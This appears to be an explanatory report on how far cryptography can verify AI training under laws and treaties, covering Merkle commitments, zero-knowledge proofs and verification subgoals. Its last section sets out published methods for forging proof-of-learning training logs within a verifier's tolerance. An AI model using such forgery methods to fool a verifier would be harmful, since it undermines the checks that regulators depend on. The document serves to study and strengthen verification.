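# Overestimating what cryptography can verify about AI training

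## What a cryptographic proof establishes, and what a verifier of AI needs to know

In AI governance, verification means checking whether a company or state has followed a rule about how it trains or uses AI systems. The prover makes a claim about its own AI work, and the verifier, such as a regulator, an outside auditor or a rival government, checks it. Their interests conflict because the evidence that would settle most questions (the model, the training data and the code) is also what the prover most wants to keep secret. Cryptographic methods let a prover show that a computation on secret data gave the stated result without revealing the data, and many proposals for AI laws and treaties rely on them. Such a proof establishes a precise claim, but that claim is often narrower than what the rule requires.

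Suppose a rule said "no training run above 10^26 operations", where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. The number comes from a California law, SB 53, which defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The law doesn't ban training above that threshold, but it requires developers who exceed it to publish and report more than others do. It also directs a state department to review the definition every year, with a preference for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

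Suppose a treaty turned the same number into a ceiling. What would show that a developer had stayed under it?

### Commitments and Merkle trees

A verifier would naturally start with the developer's own training log. Such a log might have four entries, in units of 10^24 operations: 30 for the first half of pre-training (the long initial run over a mass of text), 20 for the second half, 10 for fine-tuning and 20 for reinforcement learning. The total is 80 and the ceiling is 100. The verifier will first worry that the developer will rewrite the log once the questions begin.

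A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same output. A developer who publishes the hash of a log therefore cannot feasibly swap in a different log that matches it. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) lists two properties a commitment should have. It is binding if the prover cannot later open it to different data, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the data. The hash of a short entry is binding but not hiding, because anyone can hash 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matches. The usual fix is to attach a long random string to each entry before hashing it.

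A Merkle tree is a commitment that the prover can open one entry at a time. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an exact definition for use in public logs of website security certificates. Write H for the hash function, ‖ for joining strings end to end, and d0 to d3 for the four log entries. The tree is then:

- Leaves: h0 = H(0 ‖ d0), h1 = H(0 ‖ d1), h2 = H(0 ‖ d2), h3 = H(0 ‖ d3)
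- Middle: a = H(1 ‖ h0 ‖ h1), b = H(1 ‖ h2 ‖ h3)
- Root: R = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)

The developer publishes only R. If the verifier later asks for the fine-tuning entry, d2, the developer sends d2 together with h3 and a. The verifier hashes d2 to get h2, combines it with h3 to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with R. Any change to d2 would have produced a different root. The prefixes 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a middle value as a log entry. For a log of a million entries, the developer sends only about twenty hashes. A similarly short list of hashes shows that today's log extends last month's without altering it.

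This lets the verifier audit a small random sample of entries instead of checking them all. The verifier picks the sample after the developer has published R, when it is too late to change any entry. If one entry in twenty is false, a sample of sixty has a less than 5 percent chance of missing every false one. But the verifier also has to recognise a false entry, which it can't do from a bare number like "10". That takes some further check, such as re-execution, which means running part of the work again and comparing results.

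### What a zero-knowledge proof states

Opening an entry reveals it, which a zero-knowledge proof avoids. *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* (Garg, Goel and colleagues) gives the general form of the prover's claim as "I know w such that f(w) = x". The function f and the output x are public, while the input w, called the witness, stays private. For the toy log, w is the four entries with their random strings. The function f rebuilds the Merkle root from them and checks whether the counts add up to no more than 100. The public output x is the root R and the word "yes". The verifier learns that the counts behind R add up to no more than 100, and learns nothing else about them.

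This proof has three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The words "I know" also matter, as an example from Balan and colleagues shows. There are more 257-bit strings than SHA-256 outputs, so at least two of the strings must share a hash. Anyone can prove that such a pair exists, but nobody has found one, so nobody can yet prove that they know one.

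The sumcheck protocol uses polynomials so that a verifier can catch a false total in a short exchange, without adding up the numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes it as a building block of most large-model provers. The toy log is small enough to work through by hand. Let g(X, Y) be the polynomial, of degree one in each variable, that takes the four log values at the corners of a square: g(0,0) = 30, g(0,1) = 20, g(1,0) = 10 and g(1,1) = 20. The developer claims that these four values sum to 80.

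1. The developer sends the line s(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1), which here is 50 − 20X. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 50 + 30 = 80.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 3. The claim is now that g(3,0) + g(3,1) equals s(3), which is −10.
3. The developer sends t(Y) = g(3,Y), which is −30 + 50Y. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = −30 + 20 = −10.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5. All that remains is the claim that g(3,5) = 220, a single value that the developer proves against the commitment.

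A developer who committed to these entries but claimed a total of 70 would have to send some line other than 50 − 20X in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false claim passes that step only if the verifier's random number happens to land there, and the chance of passing the later step is equally small. Many real systems do the arithmetic modulo a prime of about 256 bits, which makes the chance negligible. A log of a million entries would need only about twenty rounds. The method is appealing for AI because matrix multiplication, which makes up most of AI's arithmetic, also consists of large sums. A working system needs two refinements to this example. The line 50 − 20X reveals the subtotals 50 and 30, so a zero-knowledge version masks it with random values. The last step also needs a commitment that the prover can open at a point off the corners, which some schemes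 achieve by building the Merkle tree over an encoded version of the data.

Soundness is usually conditional. In many practical systems, it holds only against provers with limited computing power and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Those assumptions can weaken. In December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat to it (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

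The choice of f matters more in practice than the strength of the mathematics. The toy proof shows that four numbers typed in by the developer add up to less than 100. A more demanding f would carry out the training itself, with the dataset as part of the witness and a commitment to the finished model as part of the output. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a proof of training this way for XGBoost, a method that builds models out of decision trees. Any prover who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the stated algorithm derives from it. If the algorithm and the dataset's size are public, the verifier could work out the number of operations.

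*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses the same name, proof of training, for something different. Its public inputs are the declared architecture, the training objective, a set of evaluation texts, a commitment to the model's weights and a claimed score. The weights and the intermediate values of the computation stay private. The proof establishes that the committed model reaches the score. That may be just what an auditor wants, and the work of proving it does not grow with the number of training steps, because the prover never revisits them. But the proof does not help with the 10^26 rule, because the verifier could not distinguish a model that reached the score after 10^25 operations from one that reached it after 10^27. Xia and colleagues write that a valid proof certifies that "the encoded relation holds", so someone still has to check what that relation covers.

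### What the verifier needs to know

The rule covers every run, so a proof about one run is only part of the evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the whole task into four subgoals, for rules on projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. They separate declared compute, the chips and workloads that the prover has reported, from undeclared compute, which the prover has not. The verifier has to establish that:

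- the prover did the declared work as claimed (subgoal 1.A), so that a run reported as 8 × 10^25 operations was that run;
- the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires (1.B), here a total under the ceiling, under other rules perhaps a passed safety test;
- the known data centres are fully accounted for (2.A), with no large unreported job among the reported ones;
- no data centres are hidden (2.B).

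If all four subgoals hold, the prover has complied, but if one fails, the other three give little assurance. A prover who means to cheat will do it where detection is least likely, so a regime that would catch 99% of cheating attempts on three subgoals and 30% on the fourth will catch about 30% overall. Baker and colleagues add that a prover might also spread small violations over several subgoals.

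Besides commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, proposals for verifying AI training often use three other cryptographic tools. Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on data without decrypting it. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Both keep data confidential, but neither by itself shows that anyone did the right computation. In attestation, a chip signs a statement of its identity and the software it has loaded. Attestation relies on a secret key and a small amount of circuitry inside the chip, together called the hardware root of trust, so a verifier must trust whoever designed and made the chip.

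The table matches the tools to the subgoals. Its last column lists methods that are not cryptographic proofs. These include proof-of-learning, a log of training checkpoints and data that a verifier checks by re-executing selected steps, and network taps, devices that record the traffic between machines independently of the machines' owner.

| Subgoal | Cryptographic tools that help | Other tools that help |
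|---|---|---|
| 1.A Declared work matches the claim | Zero-knowledge proofs of training or of a model's answers; attestation | Re-execution, including proof-of-learning; network taps |
| 1.B Declared models have the required properties | Zero-knowledge proofs about a committed model; attested test runs; homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation to keep the test private | Tests on separate, secured chips |
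| 2.A Known data centres are accounted for | Attestation, if the chips sign a record of everything they run | Network taps; power meters |
| 2.B No data centres are hidden | None on its own | Tracking chips from factory to disposal |

Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence can provide evidence on every row. Cryptography offers less evidence for the bottom rows, where the 10^26 rule is most vulnerable. Nvidia's H100 sustains roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so a data centre with 100,000 of them would perform 10^26 operations in 23 days, about 6 percent of a year. A verifier who accounts for about 94 percent of that site's annual computing could still miss a complete forbidden run.

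### Where a proof meets the world

What a proof about data establishes about the physical world depends on whether the inputs are true, whether the computation ran on the named hardware, and whether the prover reported everything.

The function f starts from whatever inputs the prover supplies. If a proof of fine-tuning takes an existing base model as its input, the proof doesn't cover the operations that went into the base model, although the Californian definition counts them. Provers can chain proofs together, so that the committed output of one stage becomes the input of the next, from raw data through training to the finished model's answers. Balan and colleagues described such a chain in 2025 but knew of no complete implementation. Even a complete chain would need someone to vouch for the raw data at its beginning. Some cameras now sign their photographs, for example, but cropping a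 picture invalidates the signature, and a new signature from the editing software is only as trustworthy as the software.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that a verifier cannot, in general, check a computation in zero knowledge if the computation consults an outside source, such as a physician's judgment or a laboratory test. The argument uses a table with one row for each possible secret. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros. That row's label is the secret, and anyone who looks up an entry has to name its row. A cheating prover can pick a row at random, pretend that its entries are zeros, and otherwise follow the protocol. To catch this, the verifier has to look up the row independently, which means learning its label and therefore the secret. The result holds even for a verifier with a great deal of computing time.

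This theorem covers the general case, and may not apply to particular claims. Chiesa and colleagues also show that if the outside source signs each of its answers, a prover can prove any such claim in zero knowledge, given only a secure hash function. A laboratory could sign its test results, and a power meter in a data centre could presumably sign its readings. The verifier then has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the signing key.

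A proof also doesn't show where the computation happened. It shows that a certain program produces a certain model from certain data, which is true whichever machines ran the program. A developer could declare that a cluster spent March on a modest run and prove every step of it, but carry out the run on rented chips abroad while the cluster trained something else. The proof would be valid, and subgoal 1.A would arguably be met, since the model did come from the declared run. But the verifier would believe that the cluster had spent the month on that run, so the accounting under 2.A would be wrong. Tying a run to particular chips takes attestation or an instrument at the site.

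Completeness is the hardest of the three. A zero-knowledge proof shows that some w exists and that the prover knows it, but the rule requires that no run anywhere be above the limit. A prover can establish something about every entry behind a given root, as in the toy log, but the root is no evidence that a second log doesn't exist. The certificate logs have the same weakness, since their operator could show different versions to different users, and Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The plan is for browsers to reject any certificate that does not appear in a log, so that issuers have to record them all. But a secretly trained model can run without anyone's acceptance. The nearest equivalent to the browsers' check would be a tamper-proof chip that cannot run unlicensed work, an option Baker and colleagues discuss. It would restrict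 only the chips built that way, and someone would still have to find the older ones.

### Cost and reach

Cryptographic proofs of AI training are limited both by how long they take to compute and by which facts they can establish. Proving is slow today. For a common light form of fine-tuning, Xia and colleagues' best-known example takes about a thousand times as long to prove a step as to run it. Better algorithms and purpose-built hardware can reduce that time, so a judgment that something takes too long to prove may be out of date within a year. Faster proving would not widen the set of facts that a proof can establish. If proofs took no time to compute, a developer could prove the operation count of every run it had declared, but the verifier would know no more than before about chips it had never heard of.

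The limit on what a proof can cover can also be overstated. Signatures from meters, laboratories and chips extend that coverage, though the verifier has to trust those sources. Many rules also require much less verification than a ceiling on all training would. For example, a regulator may only want to know that the model a company serves to the public is the one that passed a safety test. The company can show this with a zero-knowledge proof that links two commitments, whatever else its chips were doing at the time. Baker and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a verifier can skip some subgoals when a prover makes a positive claim about how it used its chips.

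## What AI verification proposals have asked of cryptography since 2020

The charge that AI governance overrates cryptography is only partly true of the serious literature. Most major proposals since 2020 use cryptography for modest jobs, such as preventing anyone from rewriting a log. They usually warn that zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation for large training runs. Bolder claims come mainly from blockchain projects, companies that sell proofs, forum posts and short policy summaries, though careful reports also contain a few imprecise phrases.

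### Hashes, inspectors and neutral clusters

In 2020 Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could back up their promises. They defined a verifiable claim as one that evidence and argument can make more or less likely, a much weaker standard than proof. Their recommendations ranged from outside audits to detailed measurement of the computing power behind a project. They discussed cryptography mainly as protection, with encrypted computation to keep data private and secure hardware to resist tampering. No recommendation called for a cryptographic proof of training.

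Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a more specific use of cryptography, as part of a plan for checking limits on large training runs. According to Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), built-in software on each AI chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights and compute its hash. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later collect the logs from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's record of the run.

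The hashes only prevent later changes to the record, so someone still has to redo part of the training to check it. Shavit judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for that task. The plan instead moves the checking to a neutral cluster that both sides trust, so they must agree on a building and its machines. Shavit left the design of secure and efficient checking protocols to future work.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rely on cryptography even less. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and assumed that the cheater would be a well-resourced state. They mainly argue that access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or each chip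 could sign replies to servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in a reply limits how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location.

One paper proposes that each data centre keep a register of its work and let a verifier re-run part of it in a mutually trusted facility, which it calls "a tall order", to show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. It also proposes capping the data that can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The cap would allow a model's answers through but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training, and an inspector could check it without seeing any code. The paper concludes that most of its mechanisms need years of research first.

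Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached from outside (network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three use people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). Only the on-chip layer depends mainly on keys and signatures. A full version of any layer could verify compliance alone, so a stolen chip key would not necessarily defeat the whole regime. They expect both the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. The layers that use people need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many insiders know of a violation and how loyal those insiders are.

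### Which jobs are ready

Ansari argues that the governance literature overestimates what cryptography can verify. Policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote nearly all of it, Ansari says, and they invoke on-chip meters and cryptographic attestation without asking whether anyone can build them, at what cost or against which attacker. Ansari grades twenty mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and those a treaty would need most are among the least mature. On-chip metering, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

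These grades depend more on hardware and institutions than on mathematics. Ansari rates software that checks a chip's location using signed replies as near-term, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. Ansari gives the lowest grade to a rule that a large run cannot begin until several governments have each signed an approval. Cryptographers have had multi-party signature schemes for decades, but nobody has a prototype system that would block a training run until the signatures arrived. Nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one signatory failed to respond.

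Ansari classifies proof of training as "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but lacks a working prototype. That seems too harsh for small models, since ZKBoost offers such proofs for models built from decision trees. Ansari also holds that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in conflict. This is too pessimistic about committed data, where a zero-knowledge proof offers both, but the conflict remains for facts outside the data that nobody trustworthy has signed.

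Policy summaries can blur the difference between showing that a record has not been altered and showing that it is true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) proposes starting with "cryptographic audit trails and/or self-reporting", because verification built into chips would take a few years to develop and deploy. The board, a panel of independent scientists, reports expert estimates for hardware checks that would work between states, ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility". It gives no similar warning about audit trails, although a hashed audit trail is still a self-report whose contents the developer chooses. The board does write that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight, and this applies to hashed audit trails too.

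### Plan A: control the chips first

The most ambitious recent proposal puts most of the burden on chips and sites. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, describes how the two countries could manage this without trusting each other:

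1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, with auditors from both sides in the factories and design companies.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and through the size and power use of large data centres.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which each side can inspect and monitor.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring technology for the whitesites would take another one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants to organisations developing it. Plan A's verification options include limiting traffic between racks of chips, wiping the chips' memory, and combining network taps with re-execution. Plan A also lists zero-knowledge proofs, with the usual warning that they currently require too much computation.

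The 98.5 percent figure depends on sales records, satellite-visible buildings and inspectors, and no cryptographic proof could supply it. The remainder is also large by the standard of a fixed ceiling on training runs. If a country had ten million H100-class chips, 1.5 percent would be 150,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Plan A tolerates a hidden remainder because it does not aim to enforce a strict ceiling on every run. Its forecasters calculate that a secret project with that much computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan therefore depends on the estimate of hidden chips and on a forecast of how fast they could be put to use. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about its modelling of covert projects.

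### Zero-knowledge telemetry inside secure enclaves

Some proposals combine the tools. *Governing the Hardware Substrate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes giving each chip a secret key at the factory and requiring a signed permit for training jobs above 10^26 operations. Developers would also run zero-knowledge proofs inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that protect code and data even from the machine's owner. An auditor would learn the total number of operations, the layout of the network and the type of workload, but not the model or its training data.

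An auditor who trusts the sealed area doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, because the sealed area can add up the operations and sign the total itself. Without that trust, a proof that the reported numbers add up correctly gives no reason to believe the numbers. It would be more useful for each chip to sign its raw operation counts and for the developer to prove that the signed counts add up to less than the ceiling. The auditor would not see the individual counts, but would still have to trust the chips' keys and counters. The post lists one difficulty with the proofs, that auditors may struggle to check the logic of the circuits, and doesn't estimate how much computation the proofs would need.

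### Where the overestimates come from

The boldest claims come from businesses that sell proofs. Fortune (2023) quoted a note by a founder of Modulus Labs, a startup that planned to apply zero-knowledge proofs to AI: "Cryptography is the only mechanism for keeping these powerful algorithms accountable." Similar claims that are close to true for commercial customers become overestimates under a treaty. A customer who rents computing power chooses the program and the data, and wants to know that the answer is right. A proof covers nearly all of that. Under a treaty, the developer supplies the program and the data, and the verifier also wants to know what else the developer's machines did.

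A cryptographic proof can be easy to check but too expensive to produce. Nexus' *Verification in the Age of Exponential Intelligence* claims that "all software execution can be verified cheaply". Nexus, which makes software for proving that programs ran correctly, compares the process to a crossword, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The comparison is fair about the verifier's share of the work, but the prover has to produce the proof, and Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive in the context of AI".

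The warning about how much computing proofs require can mislead, because a verifier rarely needs a proof of everything. Suppose that proving one token, a word or part of a word in a model's answer, takes a million times as much computing as generating it. A data centre that set aside 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs could still prove one token in a billion. A random audit at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of catching a developer who had falsified three billion tokens. Proofs would take more computing if each had to cover thousands of tokens of earlier text, though commitments to the model's intermediate results might avoid that. Random audits suit rules that can tolerate small violations, such as a cap on total computing, but work poorly where a single falsified step would do the harm.

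Proving is also getting faster. The organisers of a May 2026 research workshop wrote in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that proving a model's answers had long been many orders of magnitude slower than producing them, but that researchers had been closing the gap for two years. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, dispute the view that such proofs are impractical for the largest training runs. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design based on network taps and still keeps such proofs as a fallback. Cankaya, a verification researcher, has already called one working draft outdated for underestimating how soon the proofs would be viable.

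*Governing the Hardware Substrate* would have auditors use "physical and cryptographic checks" to confirm that the installed chips match a register, which would eliminate hidden clusters. This would depend mostly on the physical checks. A signature can show that a registered chip's key is still in use, but a chip that nobody registered, or that its owner never connects to the auditor, sends no signature. Zektra, a blockchain project, claims in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Training* that a proof made alongside a model's weights certifies that the developer used the correct dataset, but someone else still has to vouch for what the committed dataset contains.

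Scher and Thiergart write of inspecting chip activity in a "zero-knowledge manner", meaning that the inspection does not leak sensitive information. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof must also be sound. A sealed device that always reported "compliant" would keep the information secret without verifying anything. In one version of their scheme, a tamper-resistant processor would compare a chip's memory with the declared workload, so the assurance would come from that comparison and from trust in the processor. The loose wording doesn't weaken their argument, but a policymaker could easily read it as a promise of mathematical proof.

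**Some schemes called proofs are not cryptographic proofs.** Ansari puts proof-of-learning under the heading "Cryptographic proof-of-learning and proof-of-training", but describes a verifier that checks the training log by re-execution. A hash can show that the log hasn't changed since the developer committed to it, but it does not make a false training history harder to invent beforehand. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. A verifier who mistook the log for a cryptographic proof would have no reason to look for such forgeries.

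## Proof-of-learning and the forged training records that defeated it

Ansari classes proof-of-learning, a type of training log, as a cryptographic proof, but it was designed as an alternative to cryptography. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues accepted weaker guarantees in exchange for a check that needed little enough computation to be practical for ordinary neural networks. Within months, another group had forged such logs with less computation than training requires. A year later, members of the original team broke their own scheme with far less. Anyone who plans to check training by re-running it faces the same problem, because AI chips don't normally reproduce a training run exactly. The verifier has to allow small differences, and a forger can hide invented steps within that allowance.

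### What the prover logs and the verifier repeats

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for two kinds of dispute, neither about regulation. In one, two parties claim the same model and one of them has stolen it. In the other, a developer outsources training to other people's machines and wants to confirm that they did the work.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, works out how each weight should change to reduce the error on them, and moves the weights slightly. Along the way the prover logs:

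- the weights at regular intervals, say every 100 steps (each saved copy is a checkpoint);
- which examples went into each step, with a hash of those examples;
- the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in a step.

The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, which stops a thief from copying the log and claiming to have been first. If a dispute arises, the verifier:

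1. checks that the first checkpoint is a fresh random start, or that it comes with a valid log of its own;
2. measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the few largest moves from each epoch (one pass through the training data);
3. loads the checkpoint before each of those moves, repeats the logged steps on the logged examples, and so obtains a second version of the next checkpoint;
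4. accepts the move if the two versions lie within a set distance of each other, written δ.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid if d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε for every i. Here θᵢ is a checkpoint, xᵢ is the data logged between it and the next checkpoint, g is the training procedure, d is a distance measure, and ε corresponds to δ.

Without the first check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and claim to have started from lucky random weights. Fresh random weights follow a known distribution, and a statistical test can detect when weights no longer do. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, seven training steps on average were enough to fail the test for the smaller of two networks, and one step for the larger. A model built on an earlier model also needs the earlier model's log. The chance that all the honest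 logs pass is the product of their individual chances, so five logs that would each pass 95 percent of the time would all pass only 77 percent of the time.

The verifier saves work by checking only the largest changes between checkpoints. Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and ResNet-50 on the harder CIFAR-100 set. Each run took 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps and one check per epoch, the verifier would repeat 20,000 steps, about a quarter of the run. Jia and colleagues also expected a forged log to contain at least one implausibly large change, which this rule would find first.

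### Why a re-run gives a slightly different model

Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of adding. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives a real example in which adding the same three numbers in two different orders produces different answers, even after the machine rounds those answers from 32 bits to 16. A graphics chip splits each large calculation among thousands of threads. The order of adding can change because different chip models split the calculation differently, or because of small delays in reading memory.

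Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the differences build up. Jia and colleagues measured them on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts. Re-running a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Re-running the whole CIFAR-10 training gave an error of about 0.96, even with the same start and the same data in the same order. Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut this to 0.57, but they slowed training, lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not reduce the error for the larger network. The verifier therefore has to re-run short stretches and set δ above the error that honestly re-running a stretch produces, but well below 1.

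### A claim about cost, without a proof

Jia and colleagues required that forging a log take at least as much work, on average, as training the model honestly. In their abstract, they say their analyses and experiments show this, but neither of the paper's two theorems sets a minimum amount of work for forgery. The first shows that if each step adds independent random noise, the entropy of training (a measure of how many paths it could take) grows in proportion to the number of steps, which makes reproducing a whole run exactly infeasible. The second shows that running training backwards, from the finished model to a random start, has at least as much entropy. They state the claim about work as a conjecture because they knew of no way to prove it, and it covers only a forger who runs training backwards with standard numerical methods.

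The rest of the evidence came from testing particular forgeries. When 50 steps of training were run backwards on a small digit recogniser, errors grew quickly unless each backward step was tiny, so a forger could not save time by taking big ones. Another forgery spliced two honest logs together, one from a random start and one that began at the stolen model, so the combined log contained just one false move. The rule of checking the largest moves caught it at once, because the splice was about as long as the distance between two unrelated models. If the verifier had spent the same effort on random moves, the chance of finding it would have been 1 in 390. Jia and colleagues also saw that a forger who knew how many moves the verifier would check could supply that many large, genuine ones as decoys. They suggested checking more moves, choosing some at random, and occasionally testing the model's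 performance.

### The first successful forgery

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, noted that the claim was unproven and set out to refute it. Their forger has the finished model and the training data, invents a series of intermediate checkpoints, and slightly alters the training images until re-running the logged steps lands within δ of them. The method comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a classifier misclassifies them. A first version, which tried to reach the stolen model in a single step, failed. It left an error of 0.28, against 0.03 for an honest log, and took as long as honest training. Versions with closely spaced checkpoints worked.

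Zhang and colleagues tested these on the same two networks and on a third, ResNet-18, trained on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. A forged log can be much shorter than an honest one, but it has to be long enough to pass verification. Beyond a certain length, forging takes more time than training. The table gives the minimum and maximum lengths for their fastest method. The last column assumes that forging time is proportional to length, as their count of operations implies.

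| Model and data | Honest training steps | Shortest forged log that passed | Length at which forging costs as much as training | Implied cost of the cheapest forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | about 1,000 steps | about 6,000 steps | about 1/6 of training |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | about 1,500 steps | about 4,000 steps | about 3/8 of training |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | 20,200 | about 500 steps | about 18,000 steps | about 1/36 of training |

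The forger still came out ahead when using the weakest of four types of chip against an honest prover with the strongest.

In May 2022 Fang, Jia and two colleagues, three of the four from the original team, published a reply, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They conceded three weaknesses: a single fixed tolerance, a predictable choice of which steps to check, and the option of publishing the training data. But they disputed much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues had reported errors in reproducing honest training that were a tenth the size of those in the original paper. Fang and colleagues had seen errors that small only when they created and checked a log on the same machine, and they suspected that the forgery had been tested the same way. They also objected that the verifier, not the forger, should set the interval between checkpoints. With a checkpoint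 every 10 steps instead of every 100, the forgery failed on CIFAR-100.

They proposed keeping the data from the forger by having the prover publish only a timestamped hash of it, and they thought this made the problems easy to address. Their point about intervals was good, but their point about data was weaker, because secrecy helps only if the forger can't get similar data. Zhang and colleagues had already split CIFAR-10 into two halves with no image in common and used one half to forge a log for a model trained on the other.

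### What the tolerance lets through

A few months later the team published a stronger attack on its own protocol in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They agreed with Zhang's conclusion but argued that it understated the problem, which came from using any fixed tolerance.

A rough calculation shows why. An honest CIFAR-10 run with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 780 stretches between checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues measured an error of about 0.03 when they re-ran honest stretches of that length, so the verifier has to set δ above 0.03. A thief has the finished model and a fresh random start, which lie about 1 apart on the same scale. If the thief fills the gap with evenly spaced invented checkpoints, neighbours are 1/780, or about 0.0013, apart. The verifier accepts any re-run that lands within δ of the next checkpoint, and even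 a re-run that left the weights unchanged would miss it by only 0.0013. Every stretch passes, though no training led from the random start to the finished model. The verifier could lower δ to 0.001, but would then reject honest logs too.

Fang and colleagues tested forgeries of this kind on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, with the same data and run lengths as the original paper. Their verifier repeated every logged stretch, not just the largest moves, and the forged logs passed with errors far below the tolerance. The forger does no training and only invents checkpoints. By their count, each checkpoint takes at most the computation of one forward pass (one run of the model over a batch of examples), while an honest training step takes about three times that. For stretches of 100 steps, the forgery therefore takes less than half a percent of the computation of the training it replaces. It also needs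 no real training data, so the remedy offered in May would not have stopped it.

They also carried out the decoy attack described as a risk in the original paper. Their forged log contained five large, genuine moves per epoch, and the rest were invented with little compute. A verifier who checked the five largest moves, as the forger expected, never saw an invented one. A random audit would have exposed this log quickly, because nearly all of it was false, but it would not catch logs in which every invented stretch passes the check on its own.

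Fang and colleagues also tried, without success, to find a way to reach the stolen model through genuine training steps with little computation. No check could have detected such a forgery. They took a model from a different random start and tried updating it on each training image in turn. No image moved it closer to the stolen model, either at the start or after 200 epochs. Images generated for the purpose didn't work either. They believe no such method exists today, but they can't rule one out.

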